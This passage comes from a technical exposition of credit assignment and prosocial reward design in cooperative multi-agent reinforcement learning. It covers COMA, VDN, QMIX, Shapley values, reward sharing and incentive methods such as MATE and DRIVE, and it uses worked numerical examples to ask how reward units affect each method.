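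The two difference rewards add up to 26, which is 6 more than the team packed. The robots pack 6 extra crates by working together, and the team would lose all 6 if either robot left, so each robot's credit includes all of them. This does no harm in training, where nobody has to pay the credits out, but an employer who paid them as wages would owe 26 crates and have only 20.

The designer must also find out what would have happened under the default action, which usually takes an extra simulation for each agent. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by erasing everything the agent affected from the recorded history and calculating the team reward for what is left. The edited history may be one that could never have occurred, but the designer doesn't need to know how the system would have developed without the agent.

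### The counterfactual baseline in COMA

Foerster and colleagues wanted the benefits of difference rewards in StarCraft, a battle game that programmers cannot easily reset and replay. Their 2017 method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), trains a critic to predict the team's return $Q(s, a)$ from the state and everyone's actions. The critic then supplies the counterfactuals. Agent $i$ learns from the advantage

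$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\bigr),$$

where $\pi_i(a_i')$ is the probability that agent $i$'s current policy gives to action $a_i'$. The second term is the baseline. It replaces the default action with an average over all the actions that agent $i$ might have taken, while the others' actions stay as they were.

Suppose agent 2 is working and agent 1 works with probability 0.75. The baseline for agent 1 is $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 4 = 16$. The advantage of working is $20 - 16 = 4$ and the advantage of resting is $4 - 16 = -12$, so training makes working more likely. When the probability of working reaches 0.99, the baseline is 19.84 and the advantage of working is only 0.16, but the total would still fall by 16 crates, from 20 to 4, if agent 1 rested. The advantage shrinks because it measures how much better an action is than the agent's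 usual behaviour, so a low value does not mean that an agent contributes little.

The baseline reduces noise without changing the direction of learning on average. If agent 1's probability of working rises, its probability of resting falls by the same amount, so any number subtracted from the values of both actions cancels. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that the baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action. Earlier researchers had considered the same average, calling it "aristocrat utility", but in methods that learn values directly it was circular, because the agent's reward depended on its policy and its policy depended on the reward. COMA avoids this because the baseline's expected effect on learning is zero.

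Garrido-Merchán compares the counterfactual baseline to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment in auction theory, in which each bidder pays what its presence costs the other bidders. Both compare an outcome with what would have happened if one participant had acted differently or stayed away.

Foerster and colleagues tested the baseline by comparing COMA with a version that subtracted the average over all the agents' actions, rather than over one agent's. All agents shared the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken. COMA's average win rate was higher on all four maps: 87% against 83% with three marines, 81% against 71% with five marines, 82% against 76% with five wraiths, and 47% against 39% with a mixed team of dragoons and zealots. The confidence intervals overlap on three of the maps, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the mixed map, a simple hand-written rule (run forward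 and attack one enemy at a time) won 63% of games.

COMA's average is easy to calculate when an agent has a short list of actions, but harder when an action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. Foerster and colleagues suggested sampling some of the possible actions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to a default action but lets it change during training, because a critic's prediction is reliable only for actions it has had enough training on. A poor prediction for the default would give the agent the wrong credit.

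### Value decomposition and what its terms mean

Sunehag and colleagues took a different approach with value-decomposition networks (VDN), also in 2017. They write the forecast of the team's return as a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far. Training compares only the sum with the team reward and adjusts all the terms to reduce the error. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. Because the terms add up, this also picks the joint action with the highest total, and the agents don't need to communicate.

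The sum usually cannot match the team reward exactly. If the two robots try all four combinations of working and resting equally often, the following additive forecast has the smallest squared error.

| | Crates packed | Best additive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both rest | 0 | −1.5 |
| Only agent 1 works | 10 | 11.5 |
| Only agent 2 works | 4 | 5.5 |
| Both work | 20 | 18.5 |

We can split this forecast by giving agent 1 a term of 13 for working and 0 for resting, and agent 2 a term of 5.5 for working and −1.5 for resting. But we could also subtract 100 from both of agent 1's terms and add 100 to both of agent 2's, which would make their highest terms −87 and 105.5. The four forecasts would be the same and both agents would still choose to work, so we could not tell the two splits apart by training on the team reward, however long we trained.

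The terms are therefore fitted parts of one forecast, and comparing them doesn't show which agent is better off. Sunehag and colleagues explicitly do not require a term to be the value function of any particular reward. But the gap between an agent's own two values does describe an effect on the team reward. In every split, the forecast rises by 13 crates when agent 1 works instead of resting, and by 7 crates when agent 2 does.

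A learned split can still be informative. In the Fetch task, two agents carry objects along a maze, and the team gets 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. The learned term for each agent mostly rose just before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward signal never included who had earned it. Across seven tasks, agents with value decomposition did much better than independent learners or a single controller. But in Fetch with one narrow corridor, one agent still became lazy unless the two shared network weights, which made whatever one learned available to the other.

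Their Checkers task looks more like a comparison of welfare. The first player, which they call "very sensitive", scores 10 for the team for each apple and −10 for each lemon, while the second player scores 1 and −1. The best plan is for the second player to clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first. If the numbers are points in a designer's game, this plan is what the designer asked for. If they measured how much two people like apples, the ratio of 10 to 1 would be an interpersonal comparison that the designer made before any algorithm divided the credit.

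### Monotonic mixing in QMIX

An additive forecast can lead a team to a worse choice. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two rooms. In one room, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. In the other, both agents choose between actions A and B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one does, and 8 if both choose B. After training, VDN's additive forecast for the best outcome in the second room was 6.51, so agent 1 chose the first room and the team got 7 instead of 8.

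QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which takes the agents' terms and combines them into a forecast $Q_{tot}$ of the team's return. The network can bend and weight the terms in complicated ways that depend on the state, but it has to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Raising one agent's term can then never lower the team's forecast. Rashid and colleagues enforce this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. If each agent picks the action with its own highest term, the joint action also has the highest $Q_{tot}$:

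$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{tot} = \bigl(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1, \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n\bigr).$$

In the second room, QMIX learned the values 0, 1, 1 and 8 correctly, and the team got 8.

In QMIX, each agent's term only has to rank that agent's actions correctly. Suppose agent 1's term is 13 for working and 0 for resting. If we cube it, the values become 2,197 and 0, and a mixing network that first takes the cube root gives the same forecast as before. We could do this without changing agent 2's term. Since each agent's term can pass through its own increasing function, neither the levels nor the gaps are comparable between agents. Rashid and colleagues call the terms value functions for simplicity, but note that each is strictly a "utility function" because it does not estimate a return by itself. This engineering sense of "utility" is unrelated to preferences over lotteries.

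QMIX can find the best joint action from each agent's ordering of its own actions because the team reward supplies the group's ranking, and training finds an ordering for each agent that agrees with it. This is consistent with Arrow's result that agents' orderings cannot be combined into a satisfactory group ranking, since QMIX doesn't build the group's ranking from those orderings. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that the joint values keep the order of an agent's own actions when the other agents' actions stay fixed.

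Sometimes no such ordering exists, as with the previous section's robots in a corridor. Each robot's best side depends on which side the other picks at the same moment, so QMIX cannot represent their team reward exactly. It may also fail when an agent observes too little to rank its actions correctly. In tests on six StarCraft II maps, QMIX still did at least as well as VDN. The gap was largest on two maps with mixed types of units, where VDN could not match a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

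### Shapley values

The gaps of 13 and 7 in the additive forecast are also what the two robots would get under the best-known rule for sharing a joint product. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Let $v(C)$ be what a group $C$ can produce, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for the empty group. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

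Suppose the agents arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely, and each agent's credit is the average amount it adds on arrival. Agent 1 adds 10 crates if it arrives first and 16 if it arrives second, when it raises production from 4 to 20, so its credit is 13. Agent 2 adds 4 if it arrives first and 10 if it arrives second, so its credit is 7. The credits add up to 20, and the two agents split the 6 extra crates equally. With three or more agents, the gaps in an additive forecast need not equal the Shapley values.

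*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) presents a recent method based on this rule and lists the rule's main properties. An agent that never adds anything gets nothing, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and the credits add up to the total. If every agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it, no group gets less than it could produce by itself. In the example, agent 1 gets 13 and could have made 10 alone, while agent 2 gets 7 and could have made 4 alone.

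Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, used the Shapley value to turn a global reward into a separate learning signal for each agent, because they thought giving every agent the same reward misrepresented their contributions. *SHAQ* (2021) used it to explain why value decomposition works. It proved that in a class of games called Markov convex games, the optimal Shapley values correspond to the highest team value and give no agent a reason to leave the group.

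Even so, rewarding every action with its Shapley credit can make the team do worse. Suppose agent 1 can also pack in a way that suits working alone. It would then pack 15 crates by itself, but the two agents would pack only 19 together. Its Shapley credit would be the average of 15 and $19 - 4$, which is 15. This is more than the 13 it gets from the original method, so agent 1 would switch and the team would pack one crate fewer. With the difference reward, agent 1 would keep the original method, because switching would lower its reward from 16 to 15. Shapley credit depends partly on what an agent would have done in groups that never formed, so an action can raise the agent's credit by improving those hypothetical results while making the real one worse.

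Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents can form more than a million. Researchers therefore use approximations, some of which lose the properties that made the rule attractive.

### Teams of language models

Credit assignment has become a practical problem for teams of language models, in which one agent plans and others carry out subtasks such as searching the web. In 2025, methods such as MATPO trained planners and workers on one shared reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives each agent a separate reward based on whether the team's final answer was correct, how much the agent contributed to it, and whether the agent's calls to outside tools were valid. One language model plays all the roles, with different instructions for each.

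To calculate a worker's contribution, the method deletes the worker's part of the record and checks whether the final answer changes:

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

Here $\tau$ is the full record, $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the record without worker $m$, and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a worker's credit is 1, 0 or −1. The planner gets a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as 0.

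This is a difference reward, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. If two workers find the same fact and either would have been enough, each gets 0, because deleting one changes nothing. If the answer needs both workers, each gets 1, and the credits add up to twice the reward. The Shapley value would be 0.5 for each worker in both cases. The deletion also leaves the rest of the record unchanged, although the planner might have sent a replacement if the first worker had found nothing.

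The method scored an average of 32.56 on four sets of questions, against 30.81 for MATPO. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. Using contribution credit for the planner alone gave 47.60, and for the workers alone 48.00, so most of the gain came from using both. On FRAMES, another of the sets, the score rose only from 37.10 to 37.29. After training, about 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% negative. The paper suggests that many of the others were redundant or neutral. Some of those may have been useful backups, which get no credit under this rule.

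The method also divides each agent's rewards by their standard deviation. Because all the roles share one network, this scaling affects how strongly each role's results change it. The scaling doesn't compare anyone's welfare, since the planner and the workers have no interests of their own in getting the answer right.

### What rescaling does to credit

These credits are in the units of the team reward. If the designer multiplies the team reward by 3, the two robots' Shapley credits become 39 and 21, and their difference rewards become 48 and 30. Each robot's best action and share of the total stay the same. If the designer adds 2 to the team reward in every case, including when nobody works, the constant cancels and neither kind of credit changes. If the designer instead leaves the reward at 0 when nobody works and adds 2 in every other case, the Shapley credits become 14 and 8.

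The designer can even multiply agent 1's credit by 10 and leave agent 2's alone. Agent 1 learns only from its own credit, so it still prefers the same actions, and nobody adds the credits together again. Dividing a given team reward therefore requires no interpersonal comparison of utility. A credit of 13 means that a particular rule attributes 13 crates to agent 1, whether or not agent 1 likes packing.

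The problem of comparing utilities returns if the team reward is a sum of the agents' separate utilities. Suppose agent 1 can clean a river. Measured in each agent's own units, cleaning lowers agent 1's utility by two and raises agent 2's by three, so the team reward rises by $-2 + 3 = 1$. If the default is not cleaning, agent 1's difference reward for cleaning is +1, and it learns to clean.

If we measure agent 2's utility in units twice as large, its preferences stay the same, but its gain from the clean river falls from 3 to 1.5. Agent 1's credit becomes $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, so agent 1 learns to stop cleaning. If we multiply agent 2's utility by $k$, the credit is $3k - 2$, so agent 1 cleans only when $k$ is above 2/3.

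A different credit rule would not help. If agent 1 currently cleans half the time, COMA's advantage for cleaning is +0.5 in the original units and −0.25 after the change. Agent 2 does nothing in this example, so its Shapley credit is 0, while agent 1's is +1 before the change and −0.5 after it. In the original units, agent 1 gets a credit of 1 although it loses 2, and agent 2 gets a credit of 0 although it gains 3. Credit measures who changed the total, not who benefits. An action that raised agent 1's reward by 6 and lowered agent 2's by 5 would also earn a credit of +1. Wolpert and Tumer likewise warn that in a factored system, an agent that raises its own reward may lower another agent's by any amount.

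QMIX depends just as much on the choice of $k$, even though it needs only each agent's ordering of its actions. This ordering ranks actions by their effect on the team reward, so it can differ from the agent's own preference. By its own utility, agent 1 always ranks not cleaning first. But QMIX has to rank cleaning first for agent 1 when $k$ is 1 and last when $k$ is 0.5, because halving agent 2's numbers reverses the order of the two sums.

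## Prosocial rewards and payments between agents

Training every agent on the total gives them all the same objective. A designer can instead leave each agent its own reward and add only part of the others', which gives the prosocial reward

$$r_i + w\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

With $w = 0$ the agent is selfish, and with $w = 1$ it maximises the total, as it would with a team reward. With a weight in between, it will give up some of its own reward for the others, but only if they gain more than it loses. In a group of 100, a weight of 1 makes the agent's own reward one term among 100, so researchers often apply the weight to the average of the others' rewards instead.

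Agents can also pay each other, either a fixed share of what they earn or an amount that depends on how the others behave. In both cases, one agent's numbers enter another's objective, so the units of those numbers matter.

### What equal concern means

Suppose the row agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma puts a weight of $w$ on the column agent's payoff. Its prosocial reward is then as follows.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
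|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | $3 + 3w$ | $5w$ |
| **Row defects** | $5$ | $1 + w$ |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when $3 + 3w > 5$, which means $w > 2/3$. Against a defector, it is better when $w > 1/4$. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning best whatever the other agent does, when $w > 2/3$. If both agents have a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, each prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, but neither is mutual cooperation, and one agent exploits the other.

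Now replace the other agent's reward $r_j$ with $a r_j + b$, which represents the same preferences. The prosocial reward becomes

$$r_i + w(a r_j + b) = r_i + wa\,r_j + wb.$$

The constant makes no difference when episodes have a fixed length, but the weight has changed from $w$ to $wa$. If we halve the column agent's numbers, the row agent needs a weight above 4/3 to cooperate with a cooperator. With $w = 1$, it gets $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$ for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it defects. The column agent also has $w = 1$, but its own payoffs are now small relative to the row agent's, so it cooperates whatever the row agent does. The row agent therefore exploits the column agent, although both supposedly care about each other as much as about themselves.

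With $w = 1$ both agents maximise the sum, so mutual cooperation holds only if the factor multiplying the column agent's payoffs is between 2/3 and 1.5, as before. A designer who halves those payoffs can offset this by doubling the row agent's weight and halving the column agent's. A weight of 1 therefore means equal concern only if the rewards are in a common unit, such as apples.

### Stag hunts, where any positive weight helps

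Units matter less when cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to find it. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies games in which two agents each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. In the simplest version, two hunters get 2 each, and a forager gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone gets a low payoff $g$, because the stag gores it. Both agents hunting and both agents foraging are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first.

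Suppose $g = -2$ and an agent believes its partner will hunt with probability $p$. A selfish agent hunts only if $2p - 2(1-p)$ is at least 1, so $p$ must be at least 3/4. Agents that start doubtful therefore forage, which makes their partners more doubtful, and learning leads to the worse equilibrium. With $w = 1$, the agent adds its partner's payoff to its own, and the threshold falls to 3/8. If we halve the partner's payoffs, the threshold is 1/2, still well below 3/4.

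The units change how much the prosocial reward helps, but they can't make it harmful here. An agent that hunts saves a hunting partner from being gored and does no harm to a foraging partner, so any positive weight makes hunting more attractive, whatever the units. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma also always benefits the other agent, but the weight must be large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting.

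Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if just one of the two agents puts a large enough weight on the other's reward, hunting becomes the only stable outcome of learning. They write the prosocial reward as $(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$, equivalent to $w = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and their experiments compare $\alpha = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.5$. In the two-agent game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where a project's success depended on the lowest effort among five agents, coordination was poor even when all five were prosocial.

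They also tested games on a 5 × 5 grid. In one, a plant gave 1 point to an agent that picked it young, but 2 points to both agents if either picked it mature. A single prosocial agent helped both to wait. In another, a stag worth 5 points to each agent chased whichever agent was closer. A single prosocial agent helped little there, because untrained agents rarely stepped on the stag together and so quickly learned to avoid it.

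The researchers preferred to keep $\alpha$ at or below 0.5 because the agent then accepts a loss only if the sum of the payoffs rises. But whether the sum rises depends on the units used for each agent's payoffs. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ will give up 2 so that its partner can gain 3, but if we halve the partner's numbers, the same sacrifice lowers the sum by 0.5.

### Social value orientation

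The idea of weighting other people's outcomes comes from psychology, where social value orientation describes how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists the main types. Some people maximise their own outcome, competitive people maximise their lead over others, prosocial people maximise the collective outcome, and altruistic people maximise what others get.

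We can express these types as an angle $\varphi$, where an agent maximises $\cos\varphi$ times its own reward plus $\sin\varphi$ times the others' average. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° gives equal weight to both, and 90° is purely altruistic. For two agents, this is the prosocial reward with $w = \tan\varphi$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes dominant above about 34°. If we halve the other agent's reward numbers, this threshold rises to about 53°, so 45° is no longer enough.

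McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle differently. Their agents compare what they earn with what the others earn on average, $\bar r_{-i}$, and lose reward when the ratio differs from a target:

$$U_i = r_i - \lambda\,\bigl|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta\bigr|, \qquad \theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

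Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If both agents earn 10, the observed angle is 45°, and an agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty. If a change of units halves the other agent's numbers, the observed angle falls to about 27°, and the agent now has a reason to help the other catch up. The same change has the opposite effect in a weighted sum, another common way to model this orientation, where it makes the agent care less about the other.

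McKee and colleagues note that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number leaves the angle unchanged. This does change the agent's objective, though, because it multiplies $r_i$ but not the penalty. A designer would have to multiply $\lambda$ by the same number to compensate.

They trained populations of 30 agents, from which they drew groups of five to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. All the agents in some populations had the same target angle, while the targets in others varied around a mean. The collective returns below are averages at the end of training.

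| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, mean 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The pure altruists collected many apples but shared them very unevenly. Most of them worked for the others, while a few ate nearly everything, against their own preferences, because someone had to eat the apples. The median return was higher in the varied populations than in the uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues credit the variety, and they may be right. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, and at 45°, the only mean that both kinds of population share, variety made little difference to the collective return. Some of the advantage may come from a high average target that stops short of 90°.

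### Altruism combined with fairness

Wei and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a formula that also favours equal returns. For two agents with positive returns, it is

$$u = \bigl(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ measures selfishness, and a lower $\rho$ makes the agent care more about equality. At $\rho = 1$ the formula gives a weighted average, so the agent is indifferent to inequality. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the product $R_{\text{self}}^{\,\alpha} R_{\text{other}}^{\,1-\alpha}$, which is low whenever either return is low. Wei and colleagues mistakenly describe an agent with $\rho = 0$ as indifferent to inequality.

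A smaller $\rho$ makes the formula less sensitive to the units of the other agent's return. Multiplying that return by $a$ multiplies its weight by $a^\rho$, so doubling it doubles the weight at $\rho = 1$ but raises it by only about 15% at $\rho = 0.2$. In the limit as $\rho$ goes to 0, the agent's ranking of outcomes doesn't change. The zero point still matters, since adding a constant to either return changes the ratio between them. Its position is especially important because Wei and colleagues apply the formula separately to positive and negative returns.

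They tested pairs of agents in Cleanup, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, and ran ten trials per method. In a hard version where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents learned to clean in nine of the ten trials with the new formula. With selfish agents or agents trained on the total, one always cleaned while the other ate. Pairs with the new formula earned a combined 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for agents trained on the total and 0.12 for selfish agents. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten trials with the new formula. In Harvest, the new formula earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 and 0.49, but this comparison used a single random seed.

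Agents trained on the total therefore produced a smaller total than agents trained on something else. This is probably because they learned badly from a shared signal, as the lazy agents in the previous section did. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\rho$ by searching for values that worked well in each game. Such a weight is a training setting, so $\alpha = 0.3$ does not mean that another agent's apples matter more than one's own.

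### Judging others by one's own reward

All these methods require an agent to see the other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes that requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to what the others see and do to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best agents of this kind did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest collective return.

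In the main experiments every agent gets the same reward for the same event, so the estimates approximate the others' true rewards. If the reward functions differ, the method also removes the problem of units, because the row agent's estimate of the column agent's reward is already in the row agent's own units. Halving the column agent's numbers therefore changes neither the estimate nor the meaning of a weight of 1.

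The drawback is that the agent ignores any real difference in tastes. A commuter who is short of money would judge a shared taxi to be a bad outcome for a colleague who is late for work, even though the colleague would gladly pay for it. These agents take on only the other person's circumstances, whereas Harsanyi's observer also had to take on their preferences. This is reasonable for identical apple pickers but much less so for agents that represent different people.

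### How much reward agents must share

Instead of choosing a weight in advance, one can ask how much concern for others a game requires. Willis and colleagues let agents exchange fixed shares of their rewards. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ ends up with

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

This is equivalent to a prosocial reward with $w = (1-s)/((n-1)s)$. At $s = 1/n$ the weight is 1, and every agent receives an equal share of the total. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while each still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do, so a high $s^*$ means that agents need to share only a little.

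In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threshold of $w = 2/3$ gives a self-interest level of 0.6, so agents can keep up to 60% of their payoffs. Multiplying both agents' payoffs by the same number doesn't change this level. But if we multiply only the column agent's payoffs by 0.8, the level falls to about 0.55, because the row agent now receives less from a share of them. Multiplying them by 1.25 has the same effect, because the column agent then has more to gain from defecting. At factors of 2/3 and 1.5 the level reaches 0.5, the lowest possible value for two agents, and beyond that the game no longer meets the researchers' definition of a social dilemma. The self-interest level therefore depends on the relative units of the agents' payoffs, so two descriptions of the same preferences can have different levels.

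This problem disappears if the agents share money. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a proportion of their profits, which would give each nation a reason to protect the others' stocks even if it did not care about those nations. Each nation would then compare sums of money for itself, and rescaling its utility for money would not affect the comparison.

To estimate the level in complex games, Willis and colleagues first trained agents on their own rewards. They then lowered $s$ in stages and looked for the largest value at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best measured. They used five random seeds and 9,000 episodes per stage. For seven agents in Commons Harvest, the estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33, with a mean collective return of 540 at 0.29 and 295 at 0.33. For Clean Up, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29. An agent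 that keeps 25% of its return gives 12.5% to each of the other six, so it values another agent's apple half as much as its own.

After this training, one agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner and got its reward from its share of the others' apples. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing lowered the collective return slightly. The researchers found that the total was highest when one agent defected, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

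In both dilemmas, agents trained from scratch did best at $s^*$ rather than at $1/7$, the share at which every agent would maximise the total. Willis and colleagues think that an agent learns more easily when its reward still depends mostly on its own actions. They propose a separate share for each type of agent when agents have different roles. Separate shares could also correct for a difference in units, but only if the designer knew the difference.

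### Fixed payments

Agents can also reward each other for particular behaviour. In a method called Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent learns how much to reward the others for their actions. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount $x$. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such methods when rewards change during training.

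In a Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE adds $2x$ to each agent's payoff for mutual cooperation. If only one agent defects, it loses $x$ and the cooperator gains $x$. Let $S$ be the payoff from being exploited, with $T$ again standing for exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $P$ for mutual defection. Cooperation is then a best response to both actions if

$$x \geq \max\left\{P - S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}.$$

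With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token of 1 is just enough. If we multiply all the payoffs by 3, mutual cooperation gives each agent $9 + 2 = 11$, but an agent that defects against a cooperator gets $15 - 1 = 14$. Against a defector, cooperating gives 1 and defecting gives 3. Defection is dominant again, although neither agent's preferences have changed and we rescaled both agents' payoffs equally. The token would now have to be worth at least 3.

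This failure occurs because the token is a fixed number of points that the designer added to the game, so it loses value when the other rewards grow. It does not come from comparing two people's utilities. LIO has a similar weakness in Altmann and colleagues' experiments, which capped its incentives at the largest penalty in each original game. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the cap was 3 and the gain from defecting was 1. Once a schedule multiplies that gain by 10, no permitted incentive can outweigh it.

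### Exchanging differences in reward

Altmann and colleagues propose Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), a method in which payments grow and shrink with the rewards. It works as follows at each time step.

1. An agent whose reward is at least as good as its critic led it to expect sends that reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the number it received from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
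3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent out.

Suppose the row agent keeps exploiting the column agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It sends 5, the column agent's average is 0, and the difference is −5. The row agent ends up with $5 - 5 = 0$ and the column agent with $0 + 5 = 5$, so the two have swapped payoffs. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference is zero and the payoffs stay the same. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 and defecting yields 0; against a defector, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and the designer doesn't have to choose a token.

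The calculation assumes that exploitation has gone on long enough to bring the column agent's average down to 0. After a single defection from mutual cooperation, that average would still be close to 3. The difference would be about −2, so the defector would get about 3, the same as for cooperating.

If we multiply everyone's rewards by $c$ and add $b$, every difference is multiplied by $c$ because $b$ cancels. The final rewards are $c$ times the old ones plus $b$, so cooperation remains dominant. Altmann and colleagues extend this result to longer games by normalising each agent's returns in every epoch, or round of training.

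The experiments tested the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin game with two agents and with four, and Harvest with 12 agents. In the coin game, an agent gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. Four schedules changed the original reward $u$ as the epoch number $m$ increased.

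| Schedule | Changed reward | Effect over training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | $u(0.001m + 1)$ | Grows to 5 times its original size |
| Exponential decay | $u e^{-0.001m}$ | Shrinks to about 2% |
| Stepwise increase | $u(\lfloor 0.001m \rfloor + 10)$ | 10 times at first, then one more after every 1,000 epochs |
| Damped cosine | $0.001 + u(1 - m/4000)\cos^2(0.002m)$ | Swings between almost nothing and a falling peak |

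Because changing the rewards also changes the returns, the researchers measured cooperation directly, for example by the proportion of coins that agents collected in their own colour. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games. The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. MATE maintained its level of cooperation only in Harvest with the linear increase, and in some other cases it did worse than agents with no payments. LIO maintained cooperation under all four schedules in the four-agent coin game but lost it elsewhere.

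The formula for $x$ explains why MATE fails when rewards grow, but not why it also fails in the experiment when they decay. Smaller rewards lower the required token, so a token of 1 should be more than enough. Perhaps the tokens became too large relative to the game's own rewards and made learning harder.

### When only one agent's rewards change

The proof and all four schedules apply the same change to every agent. They show that DRIVE still works when the size of rewards changes, but they don't show what happens when each agent has its own scale. We can work this out from the method's rules.

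If we multiply the column agent's payoffs by $k$ and leave the row agent's unchanged, the rewards under mutual cooperation become 3 and $3k$. Their difference is no longer zero, so the result depends on who sends a reward in the first step. If only one agent does, the two swap payoffs, as they did under exploitation. If this happens in all four outcomes, each agent receives the other's payoff. Against a cooperator, the row agent then gets $3k$ for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the column agent gets 3 and 0. Both cooperate for every positive $k$, because each compares only different amounts of the other's reward.

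If both agents send their rewards, the difference between the rewards counts twice. Mutual cooperation then gives the row agent $3 + 2(3k - 3) = 6k - 3$ and the column agent $3k + 2(3 - 3k) = 6 - 3k$. An agent that defects against a cooperator still gets 0, so cooperation is dominant for both agents only when $k$ is between 1/2 and 2. At $k = 3$, for example, the column agent would get −3 for cooperating with a cooperator, so it defects.

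The critics determine which case applies. If they predicted the final rewards exactly, only the agent with the larger reward would do better than expected, so only that agent would send a reward. But Altmann and colleagues train their critics on normalised returns, which are on a different scale from the rewards, so both agents may send one. The published proof does not show which case holds, and the experiments did not test it.

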